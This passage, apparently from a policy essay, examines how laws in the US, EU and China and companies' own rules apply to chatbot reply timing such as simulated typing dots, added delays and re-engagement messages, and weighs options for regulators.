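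The FTC is looking at chatbot companies but not, as far as is publicly known, at response timing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how their companion products make money from engagement. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly asking about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The 2025 orders are the most relevant to delivery, since a company that tests check-ins or delays to increase engagement could have to hand over the results.

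### State laws, and the clause California deleted

California's governor signed SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, on October 13, 2025. The enacted text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the companion is not human and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

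Delivery could help trigger the first of these duties. A reasonable person is more likely to mistake software for a human if it waits, shows typing dots and sends its reply in fragments. Once the operator has given the notice, though, the law does not restrict the dots or delays. It also excludes customer service bots and many voice assistants on home speakers. An older California law, in force since 2019, covers some of these excluded cases by prohibiting people from deliberately hiding that a bot is a bot in order to sell something.

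Earlier drafts of SB 243 went further. They required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, and from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The restriction still came first in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered it. A later analysis for the California Legislature called it a limit on a "variable reinforcement schedule", the technical name for the way slot machines pay out.

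The Assembly amended the bill on the floor on September 4, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots*. The California Legislature's summary of the amended version no longer mentions the restriction, and the law doesn't include it. A marked-up text at CalMatters shows the old clause directly followed by the AI notice that seems to have replaced it. Trade groups including TechNet had opposed the bill, though this doesn't show that they caused the change.

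The clause about rewards would probably have had little effect on response delays, since a companion answers every message. It would have been better suited to randomly timed check-ins or in-app prizes. The clause about engagement was much broader and could have covered nearly any message inviting a user back. That breadth may have been its weakness, since it is hard to design a popular product without encouraging people to use it.

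New York's law took effect in November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes the law's transparency and safety provisions as similar to California's. One difference is that New York requires a notice for adults as well as minors, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The law's definition of an AI companion refers to unprompted questions about the user's emotions, so lawmakers evidently knew that such products start conversations. They used this behavior to define which products the law covers, but didn't restrict it.

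Connecticut's SB 5 is another state law that limits what companion platforms can do, according to Mills's *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026).

### China's usage reminders

Five Chinese government agencies published national interim measures for humanlike AI on April 10, 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports. The measures took effect on July 15. The draft, released in the last days of 2025, targeted addiction and other psychological harm from companions and chatbots, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment.

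According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the draft would require a provider to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to show a pop-up reminder that they are talking to AI when it detected signs of excessive use. The provider would also have to offer an easy way out and not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. This last rule comes closer to covering the farewell tactics of companion apps than anything in SB 243. However, a company could argue that a companion that answers "goodbye" with a plea obstructs nobody, because the user can still leave.

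Break reminders that appear after two or three continuous hours are a fairly crude timing rule. A user who opens an AI companion twenty times a day for five minutes each would never see one. Someone writing a long story with it might see one every evening without having a problem.

### What companies' own rules cover

AI companies publish rules about manipulation, but these mostly concern what the model writes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the model should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model from steering users toward its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation.

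Neither rule has much effect on a timer in the app. A model can refuse to write "I've been lonely without you", but it doesn't control whether the interface shows typing dots for four seconds after its reply is complete. The people who train a model usually work on its behavior, while product teams choose the animations, notifications and delays. When another company builds an app on the model, that company makes those choices, and a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic may not know about them because the delay happens after the text has left its servers.

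Usage policies could fill this gap, since they bind the companies that build such apps. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to manipulate or deceive people, and Google's policy on generative AI prohibits frauds, scams and other deceptive actions. Adding a delay to fake deliberation arguably breaks OpenAI's rule. Google's rule applies less clearly, because its examples concern acts such as impersonation and false claims of expertise. Both companies would have difficulty enforcing their rules, because they see the requests an app sends to the model but not what the app shows on screen.

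Google also has a rule about testing its most capable models for the risk of harmful manipulation. Like most such tests, these cover what a model can do with words.

Some company measures limit chatbot use, but they don't address whether a pause or typing indicator is honest. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Character.AI, a companion platform, introduced a notice after an hour of chatting and later closed open-ended chat to users under 18. But companion apps also have reasons to encourage use, as the daily rewards in Rauh's audit suggest.

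Voice may change this division, because timing is part of the model's behavior in a system like GPT-Live. A rule against manipulating users would then cover strategic silences just as it covers misleading sentences, though the company would still need to test for the silences.

### Which rules reach which timing choices

In the table, "express" means a rule names the practice, "arguable" means the rule's general wording could cover it, and "gap" means the wording probably doesn't cover it. The state-law column covers California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions. The last column covers companies' rules for how their models behave, not their usage policies.

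| Timing choice | AI Act, Article 5 | EU consumer law in force | Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | FTC powers | State companion laws | Model behavior rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Arguable, with significant harm | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Gap | Gap |
| Typing dots | Arguable, with significant harm | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Gap, beyond the AI notice | Gap |
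| Message splitting | Gap, unless part of posing as a person | Gap, unless part of posing as a person | Gap, unless part of posing as a person | Gap, unless part of posing as a person | Gap, beyond the AI notice | Arguable, if the model chooses the splits |
| Re-engagement messages | Arguable, with significant harm | Arguable | Express for fake notifications, arguable for others | Arguable | Gap | Arguable, if the model writes them |
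| Voice pauses | Arguable, with significant harm | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Gap | Arguable, if the model times them |

The only explicit rule is a proposed one, and it covers only one kind of message. Message splitting is covered least because it implies little by itself. That seems right, since a company that sends three short messages instead of one long one usually misleads nobody.

### Options for regulators

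Disclosure is the least burdensome option, and laws already require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Regulators could extend disclosure to timing by requiring a label such as "reply timing is simulated" or a "show now" button. The button seems better because a label probably wouldn't weaken the effect of the timing, and each added notice makes the others easier to ignore.

**A ban on false signals** would address the deception directly. For example, a regulator could forbid apps to indicate that a reply is still being written, searched for or considered once it is ready to send. A reply would count as ready only after any safety checks, and the rule would need a small allowance for software that evens out the pace of streamed text. Apps could still offer realistic typing to users who turn it on. The regulator could check compliance from company logs and wouldn't have to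 prove that anyone was harmed. However, a company could remove the typing dots and keep the silent delay, which users might still take for thought. The general ban on deceptive interfaces would have to cover that.

A duty to test timing would suit companies that already run experiments on their users. A company that compares response delays and adopts the most profitable one has data on whether timing changes what people do. Regulators could require it to keep those results and the timer settings, and to check whether the chosen delay also led to more refunds, complaints or failed attempts to leave. This would cost a large operator little. A small operator might be unable to detect any effect, so regulators could reasonably ask it only for a record of its settings. The risk assessments in the KIDS Act proposal could include such tests, but as proposed they cover emotional dependency, which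 is much harder to measure than a purchase.

**Limits for minors** could go further than rules for adults, because people more readily accept restrictions that protect children. New York's 2024 law on social media feeds already restricts overnight notifications to minors without a parent's consent. The same limit on companion check-ins would be easy to understand and audit, and it wouldn't require a definition of dependency. A regulator could also turn off simulated typing for minors by default. Both limits depend on knowing which users are minors. SB 243's break reminder applies only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so an operator that never asks users their age may have fewer duties than one that does.

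A ban on false signals looks like the best starting point for adults, because it doesn't depend on unsettled evidence about how strongly timing persuades people. Keeping companies from stalling customers who want to cancel would need a separate rule, and the simplest would require that canceling take no longer than signing up.
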